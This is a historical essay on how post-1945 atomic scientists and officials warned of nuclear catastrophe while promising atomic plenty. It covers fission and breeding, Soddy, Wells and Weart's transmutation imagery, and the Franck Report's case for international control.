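# Atomic scientists who warned of nuclear catastrophe and promised atomic plenty

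## The physics, the people and the two messages

In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Over the next two decades, many of the physicists who had built the bombs, and the officials they worked for, told the public that atomic energy could destroy civilisation if used in war and make people healthier and richer if used in peace. Often the same person said both, sometimes in a single speech. Some held that the benefits could come only after nations had agreed to control the weapons, while others offered the benefits as a reason to agree. During the 1950s official publicity shifted from bombs to power stations, and a few physicists proposed using the bombs to dig harbours and canals.

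### Fission, plutonium and breeding

When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually undergoes fission, splitting into two lighter nuclei and releasing energy and two or three neutrons. These neutrons can split other nuclei. The course of the reaction depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. At exactly 1 it runs steadily, and above 1 it grows, so that a single fission leads to *k*ⁿ fissions *n* generations later.

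A bomb needs *k* well above 1, and the growth must finish before the heat blows the material apart. With *k* equal to 2, eighty doublings turn one fission into about 1.2 × 10²⁴, enough to use up roughly half a kilogram of uranium. Each generation lasts around a hundred-millionth of a second, so the whole process takes less than a millionth of a second. A reactor, which physicists in the 1940s called a "pile", holds *k* at 1. Physicists in Chicago started the first one on 2 December 1942 and ran it at half a watt, and later at 200 watts. The US government's account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, describes it as easy to control. Some neutrons emerge after a delay, which gives an operator time to adjust the machine.

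Natural uranium is a poor material for either purpose. Only 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting, so no lump of natural uranium will explode, however large it is. The wartime project built enormous plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to separate out the uranium-235. In the piles, engineers instead set pieces of ordinary uranium in graphite, which served as a "moderator". Time magazine explained that a moderator slows neutrons without absorbing them. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 so much more readily that the chain reaction can keep going even in natural uranium.

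The uranium-238 in a pile is useful too, because a nucleus that captures a neutron turns within days into plutonium-239, which undergoes fission at least as well as uranium-235. Since plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can separate the two far more easily than they can separate uranium-235 from uranium-238. Uranium-235 and plutonium can each fuel a reactor or a bomb.

A uranium reactor therefore produces heat and bomb material together, because the fissions that release the heat also supply the neutrons that make plutonium. According to the Smyth Report, making a gram of plutonium a day releases 500 to 1,500 kilowatts of heat. Making a kilogram a day would release up to 1.5 million kilowatts, close to the 2 million that engineers then expected from the Grand Coulee Dam. The first production pile at Hanford, in Washington State, ran at 250,000 kilowatts and made about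 a hundred kilograms of plutonium a year, according to figures from the physicists Richard Garwin and Georges Charpak that Milan quotes in *Arithmetic of power and plutonium*. At about six kilograms per bomb, that is enough for about sixteen bombs a year.

Hanford produced no electricity. The wartime piles ran at temperatures too low to drive a turbine efficiently, though they could make plutonium and, as the physicist Lee DuBridge remarked, supply a sizable city with hot water. A power station needed a much hotter reactor, built from materials that would survive the heat without absorbing too many neutrons, and nobody had one. So although the same process can yield both plutonium and electricity, in 1945 plutonium was already in production while a power reactor still had to be designed.

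The largest hopes for power rested on a further step called breeding, which means making more fissile material in a reactor than the reactor consumes. A breeder must get more than two neutrons from each fissile nucleus it uses up: one to continue the chain reaction, one to turn a nucleus of uranium-238 into a replacement, and a little over to cover losses and leave a surplus. In *The Future of Atomic Energy*, DuBridge (1947) pointed out that the world had been mining about 1,000 tons of uranium a year, which contained 7 tons of uranium-235. Even if all the uranium-235 went to American industry, it would add the equivalent of only about 3 per cent to the country's coal supply. Uranium-238 is 140 times as abundant. If all of it were turned into plutonium, the same 1,000 tons would match 3 billion tons of coal, one and a half times the world's annual production before the war. DuBridge added,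 correctly at the time, that nobody had yet shown the conversion to be practical.

### A pound of uranium, fast and slow

DuBridge told an audience from the gas industry that one pound of uranium-235 gives as much heat as about 1,500 tons of coal. A power station that turned a tenth of that heat into electricity would supply 125 kilowatts for a year, enough for about a hundred American homes today. If the whole pound split at once, it would explode with somewhat more than half the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

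*Yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki nuclear explosions*, a 1985 report by J. Malik of the Los Alamos laboratory, gives the best estimates of the two bombs' force. It puts the Hiroshima bomb at 15,000 tons of TNT, plus or minus 20 per cent, and the Nagasaki bomb at 21,000 tons, plus or minus 10 per cent. President Harry Truman had announced 20,000 tons for Hiroshima, but according to *Physics Today*, physicists at Los Alamos knew at the time that this was too high.

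*The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, by the US Strategic Bombing Survey, describes what those energies did. At Hiroshima, fire burned out 4.4 square miles of a city with 13 square miles of buildings, and 70,000 to 80,000 people died or went missing. At Nagasaki, hills confined the worst damage to 1.8 square miles, and 35,000 to 40,000 people died. Later estimates of the deaths are higher. The survey also compared the bombings with the fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945, which destroyed nearly 16 square miles and killed about as many people as the Hiroshima bomb. Many of the warnings left out this comparison. With one atomic bomb, a single aircraft could now cause destruction that had previously required a fleet.

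The Hiroshima bomb released about as much energy as burning 2,500 tons of coal, an amount the United States of 1947 burned roughly every two minutes. The bomb was a weapon because it released that energy so quickly. Anyone who wanted the benefits of nuclear energy had to learn to release it slowly and in quantities thousands of times greater.

### Physicists, officials and journalists

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, split its work among several sites. The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago built the first pile and worked out how to produce plutonium. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bombs under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The Smyth Report calls the work at Los Alamos the last stage, to which all the rest had been leading. Chicago finished most of its task earlier, and its scientists were arguing about the weapon's future during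 the war. The Franck Report, written there in June 1945, advised against a surprise attack on Japan.

For two months after Hiroshima, the scientists kept fairly quiet in public at the War Department's request. In October, a bill came before Congress that they believed would hand atomic research to the army. In response, people from every major laboratory of the project met in Washington by the end of the month to form the Federation of Atomic Scientists (Drueding, *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, 2004). Early in 1946 it became the Federation of American Scientists (Federation of American Scientists, *Striving For A Safer World Since 1945*). From the start, its aims included putting atomic energy under international control and devoting it to peaceful uses, and by 1948 it had nearly 2,500 members (Federation of American Scientists, *Our History*).

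Most of these campaigners were young. Of 23 delegates at the Washington office in November 1945, only six were 35 or older. Drueding finds it more telling that Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, James Conant, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence, who all already had influence in government, stayed outside the movement. "The atomic scientists" were therefore at least two groups, one that lobbied in public and one that gave advice in private.

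Chicago scientists also started the movement's magazine. The chemist and editor Eugene Rabinowitch, who had written most of the Franck Report, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* with John Simpson, Hyman Goldsmith and others (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2017). The six-page first issue came out in December 1945. The clock set at a few minutes to midnight, now better known than the magazine, appeared on the cover in 1947.

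The main official body was the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency that took over the project's plants and laboratories in January 1947. It made the country's nuclear weapons and also promoted peaceful uses of atomic energy. Truman had first proposed this combination when he asked for one commission to develop atomic energy for military, industrial, scientific and medical purposes. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the AEC a General Advisory Committee (GAC) of nine civilians, appointed by the President, to advise on scientific and technical matters. Oppenheimer chaired the committee until 1952, and Conant, Fermi and DuBridge were members from the start.

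A separate United Nations Atomic Energy Commission was trying to negotiate international control in the same years, and the names are easy to confuse. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1947) led the first issue to feature the clock with a report from the UN body, which the magazine's introduction to a 2023 reprint mistakenly attributes to the American agency.

Journalists had no single institution, but some had close ties to the Manhattan Project. William Laurence of *The New York Times* was its official reporter and watched the bombing of Nagasaki from the air. Journalists also made some of the wildest promises. In 1945 the science writer David Dietz expected motorists to drive for a year on a pellet the size of a vitamin pill, while the *General Summary* of the Smyth Report said there was no immediate prospect of atomic cars.

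Some physicists, as well as reporters, exaggerated the prospects for atomic power. In September 1945 Mark Oliphant, a physicist who had worked on the bomb, said that secrecy would give no protection against its misuse, that costs would fall sharply, and that atomic power stations could be running within ten years. The Spectator's *Atomic Power in Industry* took this as a reason for Britain to spend heavily. The following April John Wilmot, the Minister of Supply, was more cautious and doubted that atomic power would be widely used in industry within ten years, The Spectator (1946) reported. DuBridge himself blamed "over-enthusiastic" scientists as well as the press. His audience in 1947, the Pacific Coast Gas Association, presumably welcomed hearing that its business was safe for decades, but his arithmetic on fuel and cost did not depend on whom he was addressing.

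### The warning and the promise

The most complete short version of the warning came from the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, a fundraising body led by Albert Einstein. In November 1946 it began a campaign to raise a million dollars to teach the public six statements, printed in the Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946). The committee said that countries could now make atomic bombs cheaply and in large numbers, that there was no military defence and none would come, and that other nations would rediscover the secret. It also said that preparing for atomic war was futile and would ruin the social order, that if war broke out the bombs would "surely destroy our civilization", and that the only solution was international control and, eventually, the end of war.

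The committee called these statements of fact. Some were, but the fifth was a forecast. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946, too few to destroy a civilisation, so the claim makes sense only for the stockpiles that an arms race would build. The committee was therefore warning that if nations raced to build atomic weapons and then went to war, they would suffer destruction against which they had no defence. The *General Summary* was more careful. Its often-repeated remark that civilisation might gain "the means to commit suicide at will" refers to a hypothetical process that would turn a few per cent of ordinary matter into energy. Fission converts only about a tenth of one per cent, and only in rare materials.

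The promise had three parts. Reactors would supply power, and they would also produce radioisotopes, radioactive forms of elements that doctors and researchers could use as tracers and sources of radiation. Together these would bring general wealth and health, the hope that "atomic plenty" refers to. People who agreed on the first two parts could disagree enormously about the third. The *General Summary* predicted slow growth towards an industry perhaps as large as electronics, with power for special purposes and plentiful radioisotopes in about ten years. In his message to Congress of 3 October 1945, Truman said the discovery might prove more revolutionary than the wheel (Truman Library, 1945). Einstein (1947) compared it with fire in a letter asking for donations, but the letter focuses on the danger and promises no riches.

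Truman also joined the two messages in one sentence, calling atomic energy "so full of potential danger and at the same time so full of promise". This can sound inconsistent, because anyone who believes a technology may end civilisation would seem to have more reason to stop it than to promote it. Pursuing the promise also increases the danger, since reactors built for peaceful purposes produce plutonium, which can be used in bombs.

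Strictly speaking, the two messages don't contradict each other, because the warning describes what happens if nations race and the promise describes what could happen if they don't. The real disagreement is over how much risk the benefits are worth. DuBridge thought the world would be getting "a tremendous bargain" if it gave up every peacetime use for ever to make sure that nobody used atomic energy in war again. But he did not expect this to be necessary, since controlling the weapons need not mean losing all of the benefits.

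### Chronology, 1939–1963

- **January–February 1939:** Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann publish chemical evidence that uranium splits; Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explain it and name it fission.
- **2 December 1942:** The first pile runs in Chicago.
- **11 June 1945:** James Franck's committee submits its report to the Secretary of War.
- **16 July 1945:** The United States explodes the first atomic bomb in New Mexico.
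- **6 and 9 August 1945:** American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- **3 October 1945:** Truman asks Congress for an atomic energy commission and proposes talks on international control.
- **November–December 1945:** The Federation of Atomic Scientists and the *Bulletin* begin work.
- **16 March 1946:** A board of consultants hands the State Department's committee the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.
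- **1 August 1946:** Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act.
- **30 December 1946:** The UN commission approves its first report on control; the Soviet Union and Poland abstain.
- **29 August 1949:** The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- **31 January 1950:** Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead, against the GAC's advice.
- **20 December 1951:** An experimental breeder reactor in Idaho generates electricity.
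- **1 November 1952:** The United States tests its first thermonuclear device.
- **8 December 1953:** President Dwight Eisenhower gives the "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations.
- **1957:** The AEC starts Project Plowshare to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosions; in December the Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania begins to supply electricity.
- **5 August 1963:** The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union sign a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

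## Transmutation as an image of both destruction and paradise

Scientists were already predicting both disaster and abundance from atomic energy in 1903, thirty-five years before Hahn and Strassmann split uranium. Many of them described it with a word from alchemy, "transmutation". The historian Spencer Weart argues in *Images of nuclear energy* and two books that people took their ideas of atomic doom and paradise from old symbols such as transmutation, long before nuclear bombs or power stations existed.

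In physics, transmutation is the change of one element into another. It happens when the number of protons in a nucleus changes, because that number determines the element. Transmutation occurs naturally in radioactive decay. A uranium nucleus emits an alpha particle, made of two protons and two neutrons, and becomes thorium. After several more steps it becomes radium, then the gas radon, and eventually lead. Physicists can also cause transmutation by bombarding nuclei with particles, as in fission and the production of plutonium in a reactor.

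Alchemists used the word "transmutation" for making gold out of cheaper metals. In many of their writings, the metal first had to "die", turning black and rotting in the vessel, before it could return in a perfect form. They believed the philosopher's stone, the substance that would bring this about, was also an elixir of life. Alchemy therefore already had a story in which destruction comes before perfection and a single discovery brings both wealth and health.

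Transmutation's associations with destruction and paradise came together in Montreal in 1901, when Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy realised that radioactive atoms were turning into other elements. According to Weart's 1991 account in the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency, when Soddy cried out that this was transmutation, Rutherford begged him, for Heaven's sake, not to use the word, but Soddy used it for years.

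### Soddy's bottle of uranium

Soddy set out his reasoning in popular lectures at Glasgow in 1908, which he published as *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909). He estimated that radium gives off about two million times as much energy over its whole life as the same weight of coal does when burned. Since uranium decays into radium, it must hold all of that energy and a little more. He showed his audience a bottle containing about fourteen ounces of uranium, worth roughly one pound sterling, and told them it held the energy of nine hundred tons of coal. (The true figure for uranium decaying to lead is nearer three hundred.) Radium was remarkable only because it changed so quickly. It closely resembled barium and calcium chemically, and they were not known to decay at all, so Soddy inferred that every element probably held a similar amount of energy. Anyone who learned to transmute elements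 at will could release that energy.

Atomic energy could serve as a fuel or an explosive, depending on how fast it was released. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), by the historians Lawrence Badash, Elizabeth Hodes and Adolph Tiddens, collects what scientists said about this in the decades before fission was discovered. The chemist William Ramsay said in 1911 that if radium released its energy as quickly as guncotton does, it would be an explosive nobody had dreamt of, and that if people could control the rate, it would be a useful source of power.

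The most extreme hopes and fears depended on the further assumption that all matter was fuel. In 1903 Soddy called the earth a "storehouse stuffed with explosives", possibly waiting for a suitable detonator, and Rutherford joked that an explosive wave might turn the whole globe into helium. If all matter was fuel, wealth could also be unlimited. The assumption was wrong. Iron, for instance, can release practically no nuclear energy, because its nuclei are among the most tightly bound.

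Soddy then admittedly speculated about why the alchemists had credited the same stone with two seemingly unrelated powers, transmuting metals and prolonging life. The pairing made sense if transmutation was the key to energy and energy was the life of the physical universe. He liked to think that the legend was an echo of a forgotten race that had mastered transmutation. Such people could have thawed the poles and made the world "one smiling Garden of Eden". They could then have lost everything "by a single mistake", and the story of the Fall of Man might be a memory of the disaster.

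The lectures nevertheless end in hope, with a future in which only ignorance limits the supply of energy. Soddy did not care about the alchemists' gold. *Transmutation, a Vital Problem of the Future* (Soddy, 1912) explained that turning silver into gold would probably be ruinous, because it would take far more energy than the gold was worth. The danger he feared at this stage was an accident. By 1915, with Europe at war, he was warning the public about atomic weapons and arguing that people had to learn to live without war before someone found out how to release atomic energy.

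### Wells puts the war before the plenty

H. G. Wells had already imagined that war in *The World Set Free* (1914). He dedicated the novel to Soddy's book and acknowledged that long passages came from its eleventh chapter, the one with the bottle and the Garden of Eden. In the novel, a Professor Rufus repeats Soddy's lecture in Edinburgh, with the same bottle. But Wells reversed the order of Soddy's legend, in which people live in paradise and then destroy it, by making them go through the destruction first.

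In Wells's novel, a chemist called Holsten makes a speck of bismuth disintegrate in 1933 and finds that the end product is gold. Walking through London the next day, he feels like an idiot who has given a nursery "a box full of loaded revolvers". He thinks of keeping the discovery secret, but decides that somebody else would make it within twenty years. Atomic engines come into use in 1953. They make their owners enormously rich and throw millions of miners and steelworkers out of work, and the gold they produce as waste wrecks the currency. War breaks out in 1956. Aeroplanes drop atomic bombs on more than two hundred cities and military centres, and the bombs go on exploding for weeks or years.

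The surviving rulers then meet at Brissago, in the Alps, and declare a world government. It feeds and houses the refugees with the help of atomic power, issues money that people can exchange for a fixed amount of energy, and reorganises farming until less than one per cent of the population grows all the food.

In Wells's book, cheap energy at first makes most people poorer, because no government has a plan for sharing the gains. Plenty arrives only after the bombs have frightened the rulers into giving up their separate states. This can be read as the alchemists' death and rebirth on the scale of the planet, but Wells also made a political argument that doesn't depend on that reading. In a 1921 preface he said the book's main thesis was that science had made separate sovereign states impossible. By then he was less sure that catastrophe would lead to a better world. The world war had produced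 only a "poor little League" of Nations, and he wondered whether the disaster had been too small or too slow to shock people into anything better.

### What Szilard took from the novel

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who first conceived the nuclear chain reaction, read the novel in Berlin in 1932. In *Reminiscences*, drawn from tapes that his widow helped edit after his death, Szilard (1968) said that the novel made a great impression on him, but that he took it for fiction and did not wonder whether such things could happen.

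In September 1933, Szilard read a newspaper report that Rutherford had told the British Association that talk of using atomic energy on an industrial scale was "moonshine". Rutherford had sound reasons. At his laboratory in Cambridge, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than the reactions released. Szilard thought this over as he crossed a London street and saw a way round the problem. If some element gave out two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it would keep the reaction going without any machine.

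Wells's novel contains nothing like a neutron chain reaction. Its bombs work by an imaginary chemical trigger, and James Chadwick did not discover the neutron until 1932. But the novel mattered to what Szilard did next. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he later assigned it to the British Admiralty, the only way he knew to keep it secret. He said he understood what a chain reaction would mean "because I had read H. G. Wells". He was speaking more than twenty years later, when the connection made a good story, but the secret patent is documented. When he applied, he had not yet found an element that would work, and his first candidate, beryllium, proved useless.

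### From Stimson's diary to the "alchemical industry"

Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, spoke of the same extremes before anyone had tested a bomb. On 31 May 1945 he opened a meeting of the Interim Committee, a small group advising on the weapon and what should follow it. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Lawrence attended as scientific advisers. In his diary entry for that day, reprinted by the online magazine Inkstick, Stimson wrote that he had told them the project might mean "the doom of civilization or it might mean the perfection of civilization". It might be "a Frankenstein which would eat us up", or it might help make peace secure.

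Stimson did not mention transmutation, and his advisers could have given him good reasons to fear doom. But no estimate of kilowatts or costs leads to "perfection". His Frankenstein comparison also has a link to alchemy, because Mary Shelley's hero begins by studying the alchemists. *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, Scientific American's review of Weart's later book, reports that a radio broadcaster made the same comparison on the day Hiroshima was bombed.

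Sometimes alchemy was only a label. The New Republic (1947) wrote that atomic energy was becoming the basis of an "alchemical industry", but it treated transmutation simply as a way to make nuclear fuel. According to the article, two or three pounds of nuclear fuel a day would power a city like Pittsburgh, but whether anyone should build the plant depended on its cost compared with coal. Atomic cars were a remote prospect because a reactor needed at least fifty tons of shielding. The article was equally restrained about weapons, and said it was doubtful that bombs thousands of times more powerful were at hand. It promised no golden age and ended with the victims of Hiroshima.

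William Laurence, the Manhattan Project's official reporter, wrote very differently. In *The Hell Bomb*, Laurence (1950) describes Los Alamos as a "Dantesque world" with something supernatural in the air. When he asks the physicist Hans Bethe about the hydrogen bomb, Bethe answers that it could equal a million tons of TNT, and behind him the Sangre de Cristo mountains, whose name Laurence translates as "Blood of Christ", turn red in the sunset. Laurence added the imagery of blood and fire to an estimate that came from physics and later proved correct. Yet he also used physics to dismiss the chemist Francis Aston's 1922 warning that an experiment might set off all the hydrogen on earth and turn the planet into a new star. Laurence explained that scientists had shown by 1945 that this was impossible, because ordinary hydrogen will not burn in this way under the conditions found on earth.

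Seven years later, in 1957, Laurence instead promised that atomic power would make up for natural inequalities between countries and so make universal peace "inevitable" (American Heritage's *Mystery And Hope* (2025)). Officials were already making similar promises. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the AEC, had put transmutation of the elements first in his most famous list of coming wonders.

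### Did the images come before the facts?

Weart set out his thesis in *Nuclear Fear* (1988) and revised it in *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* (2012). He finds that death rays, utopian cities and an energy that could both create and kill all appear in the earliest writing about radioactivity. He traces these images to alchemy, and perhaps to something deeper in the mind, rather than to a realistic appraisal of what nuclear energy could do. He argues that the images later made nuclear energy a "condensed symbol" of industrial and bureaucratic power, which is why people have fought over it so bitterly. The philosopher Robert Crease recounts in *Nuclear fear revisited* that Weart also found that the plots of nuclear disaster stories closely resemble those of disaster stories that predate modern technology.

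The dates of the remarks that Badash and colleagues collected support only half of the first claim. The hope came before the measurements of radium's energy, but the fear appeared at the same time as them. In 1900, before anyone had worked out how much energy radium gives off, the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton was already asking whether it would provide the alchemists' ever-burning lamps. The image of an exploding planet appeared in 1903, when Soddy had begun to write about the quantity of energy involved, and when Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium keeps itself warmer than its surroundings.

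Calculation also explains why scientists linked destruction with paradise. By 1920 the astronomer Arthur Eddington could estimate the energy available from the weights of atoms. Four hydrogen atoms weigh 4 × 1.008 = 4.032 units and one helium atom weighs 4, so if hydrogen turned into helium, 0.8 per cent of the mass would become energy. From similar figures Aston worked out that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back, which is about right for an engine that wastes no energy. Eddington didn't need the idea of a philosopher's stone to wonder whether people would use such energy for their well-being or their suicide. Nor did the Oak Ridge scientists need it to declare in November 1945 that atomic power could make life immensely better or destroy it entirely.

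The energy in a pound of uranium can be calculated, but arithmetic does not explain the references to Eden, the perfection of civilisation or inevitable peace, or why ruin should lead to renewal. Weart's explanation of these ideas is a good one, although Wells's politics and ordinary religious belief could have produced much the same thing.

Szilard, who hid a patent because of a novel, is one excellent example of his second claim, that the images shaped how people received the facts. The claim is harder to reconcile with how physicists reacted to the discovery of fission in 1939. If the images strongly influenced anyone, they should have influenced nuclear physicists. Yet Badash and colleagues found that, after forty years of such talk, the discovery surprised physicists and led to little moral reflection, even though the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge. Most nuclear physicists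 thought that a weapon, if it ever came, would be the next generation's work.

The historian Michael Gordin admired the 2012 book but complained in Physics Today that it left out the political history of how governments and companies produced nuclear weapons and power. *Nuclear Fear*, the Publishers Weekly review of the first version, was less favorable and referred to symbols that "supposedly" pervade public thinking. That doubt is fair, because finding an image in films and newspapers does not prove that it influenced the people who saw it. The physicist Karl Darrow had much earlier questioned the link with alchemy. In *Contemporary Advances in Physics, XXII* (1931), he denied that transmuting the elements was an age-old dream, since nobody centuries ago knew what the elements were. People had dreamed of turning lead into gold, but Soddy's main point was that the gold would hardly matter.

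Richard Sclove argues in *From Alchemy to Atomic War* that alchemy, religion and fiction helped Soddy foresee atomic war and even contributed to his scientific discoveries. Rutherford distrusted such influences and reasoned from the best experiments of 1933, but he was wrong about the future of atomic energy. So it is also too simple to treat the imagery as a distortion that careful calculation would have corrected.

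Weart says openly in *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* (2012) that he supports nuclear energy. In a Physics Today interview, *Questions and answers with Spencer Weart*, he traced much of the public's anxiety to distrust of the authorities, and said that the only lasting cure was for them to become more trustworthy. This counts against any suspicion that he blames public fear on old myths to make it look irrational.

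## The Franck Report and the argument that benefits depend on control

Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago began planning for peacetime in 1944, partly because they were running out of work. *Journal of Glenn T. Seaborg* (Seaborg 1992), a diary that the chemist reconstructed from laboratory papers, describes a meeting on 22 November at which Arthur Compton, who headed the plutonium research, said that the laboratory's work for Hanford was almost complete and asked what its next objective should be. The metallurgist Zay Jeffries also told the meeting that his committee had just drafted a report on the future of "nucleonics", the wartime name for nuclear science and its industrial uses. *Prospectus on Nucleonics* surveyed the uses of atomic energy in research and industry, and called for an international administration with police powers over the means of atomic warfare. A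 week later Compton told the army that the nation's welfare required the research to continue after June 1945, when the Hanford work was due to end.

The following June, seven of the scientists wrote to the Secretary of War, mostly about bombs, even though they needed new projects and so had an obvious reason to stress the benefits of atomic energy.

### Four claims

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. After Compton reported this in Chicago, the physicist James Franck led a group that formed a committee to study the question, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Its members included Seaborg, Szilard and Rabinowitch. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, dated 11 June, built their case on four claims:

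1. Other nations will be able to make atomic bombs within a few years, however carefully the United States keeps its secrets.
2. Science cannot promise a defence against these bombs.
3. Only an international agreement, backed by real inspection, can therefore protect any country.
4. Once nations have made that agreement, the plants and fissile material meant for bombs can serve peaceful purposes.

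The scientists' movement later took the first three claims to the public (Smith, 1965, *A peril and a hope*), and the Emergency Committee included them in its six statements.

The Franck Report says that benefits would follow an agreement, but not that they depend on one. It makes the claim almost in passing, in reply to the objection that Congress and the taxpayers would want a return on the money spent on the bomb. After an agreement, it says, the installations and explosive material would be free for power production, large engineering works and the mass production of radioactive materials. A country can run power stations while it also builds bombs, but the two programmes compete for the same plutonium and uranium-235, and in an arms race the bombs would probably come first.

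### How the race would run

The committee considered whether the United States could stay safe by keeping its secrets, by cornering the supply of uranium, or by building more bombs than anyone else.

The Franck Report argued that secrecy would gain a few years at most. British scientists already knew the basic facts, the French could catch up quickly, and Soviet physicists had understood the implications by 1940. Western countries controlled the largest known uranium deposits, but the Soviet Union covered about a fifth of the earth's land and probably had large deposits of its own. The report estimated that other nations might take three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw even. The first estimate was accurate, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project,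 had expected that to take about twenty years. The second estimate was much too short if drawing even means having as many weapons, because the Soviet Union did not match the American arsenal until the late 1970s.

The Franck committee thought a larger stockpile might invite an attack, because a rival who feared falling behind would be tempted to strike first. The rival could hide bombs in American cities and set them all off at once. The United States would then have to retaliate by air, perhaps against a country whose people and factories were widely scattered.

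The Franck Report based its damage estimate on a bomb containing 20 kilograms of fissile material, of which 6 per cent, or 1.2 kilograms, undergoes fission. This releases about as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT, which the committee expected to destroy about three square miles of a city. Ten tons of fissile material would fill roughly 500 such bombs, enough to destroy 1,500 square miles. The committee claimed only "500 square miles upwards", which leaves a generous margin for bombs that miss. They wrote that it would be easy to pick out a hundred areas of five square miles whose destruction would stagger the country. They expected a bomb of this power in ten years, but the one that destroyed Nagasaki two months after the report was slightly more powerful.

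The only other protection the Franck Report identified was to scatter the country's industry and city-dwellers until no 500 square miles was worth attacking. The report admitted that this would be staggeringly difficult, and easier for a government that could order people to move.

The weakest of the four claims is that only an agreement can protect a country. Franck and colleagues considered the fear of retaliation, but they had in mind slow bombers and bombs smuggled into cities. From 1960 the United States had missile submarines that no enemy could count on destroying in a surprise attack. No country has used an atomic weapon in war since 1945, probably in part because of the fear of retaliation, although luck may also have played a part.

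### The case against surprise

If an agreement was the only thing that could protect the United States, the way the country revealed the bomb mattered more than anything the bomb could do to Japan. Franck and colleagues assumed that every nation would want to prevent atomic war and that only mistrust could prevent an agreement. A government that had developed such a weapon in secret and then dropped it without warning would struggle to convince others that it wanted to abolish the weapon. They pointed out that the United States had large stocks of poison gas but did not use them, and that polls showed the public opposed using gas even to shorten the war. They also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to resist, since ordinary bombing would already have reduced its major cities largely to ashes.

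The Franck committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations. Kutchesfahani (2020), in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, describes this as advice not to use the bomb against the Japanese, which is a little too simple. The committee objected to an unannounced attack, but allowed that the United States might still use the bomb after a demonstration if the United Nations and American opinion approved, perhaps following an ultimatum.

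Nobody can say whether a demonstration would have saved the chance of an agreement. Negotiations over the following years failed, as the committee had feared, but there was already little trust before Hiroshima. The Soviet government had started its own bomb project during the war, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb in the same month as the Franck Report.

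### Rationing the ore or counting every pound

Franck and colleagues suggested two levels of control, which nations could adopt separately or together.

The simpler form of control was to ration uranium ore. Agents of an international board would live at the mines and allot each nation too little ore to produce fissile material on a large scale. Rationing would also make atomic power impossible. The committee accepted this loss because small quantities of uranium would still yield enough radioactive material to revolutionise its use in science and industry. Rationing would therefore "not eliminate the main benefits" of nucleonics. In June 1945, these scientists did not think the promise of atomic energy depended on electricity.

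The Franck Report was right that radioisotopes need far less uranium than power does. From 1946 the pile at Oak Ridge supplied them to hospitals and laboratories while running at no more than about 4,000 kilowatts. At the Smyth Report's rate of roughly a gram of plutonium a day for every thousand kilowatts, such a pile would take about four years to make enough for one bomb. Hanford's first pile could do it in about three weeks. Rationing uranium would keep every country nearer to Oak Ridge's scale than to Hanford's. The proposal is also evidence that the committee was not merely advertising its own field, since it would have ruled out large-scale nuclear power, the largest industry the field could hope for.

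The more ambitious level of control would let nations produce as much as they liked, while inspectors kept exact accounts of every pound of uranium mined. This would preserve atomic power but require much more trust. The accounts would become harder to keep once breeding began, because the same pound of fissile material would be used repeatedly to make more from thorium, which inspectors would then have to track as well.

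Even perfect accounting would not remove the main danger, because a nation could obey every rule until it had a large stock of fissile material, then leave the agreement and quickly turn the stock into bombs. The committee mentioned a possible remedy, denaturing, which means diluting the material to make it useless for weapons. Control could therefore allow atomic power only if it was the harder and less certain kind.

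### The text the public read

In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Manhattan Project to declassify the report, as part of a campaign for civilian control of atomic energy. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, reproduces the list of eight changes officials required before releasing it. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed the altered report on 1 May. The edited text, *The "Franck Report"* (1945), differs from the original in ways that affect the argument.

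| Subject | Original, June 1945 | Text released in 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Power compared with a rocket bomb | A million times greater | A thousand times greater |
| A bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT | Expected in ten years | Perhaps possible already |
| Effect of the first bombs on Japan | Doubtful that they would break its resistance | No such doubt |
| Breeding | Would give a "really substantial stockpile" of bombs in five or six years | Passage missing |
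| How to keep a lead in a race | Make bombs at full capacity in peacetime, without relying on civilian industry to convert | Passage missing |
| How other nations might see the United States | As a "nascent Germany" | Sentence missing |

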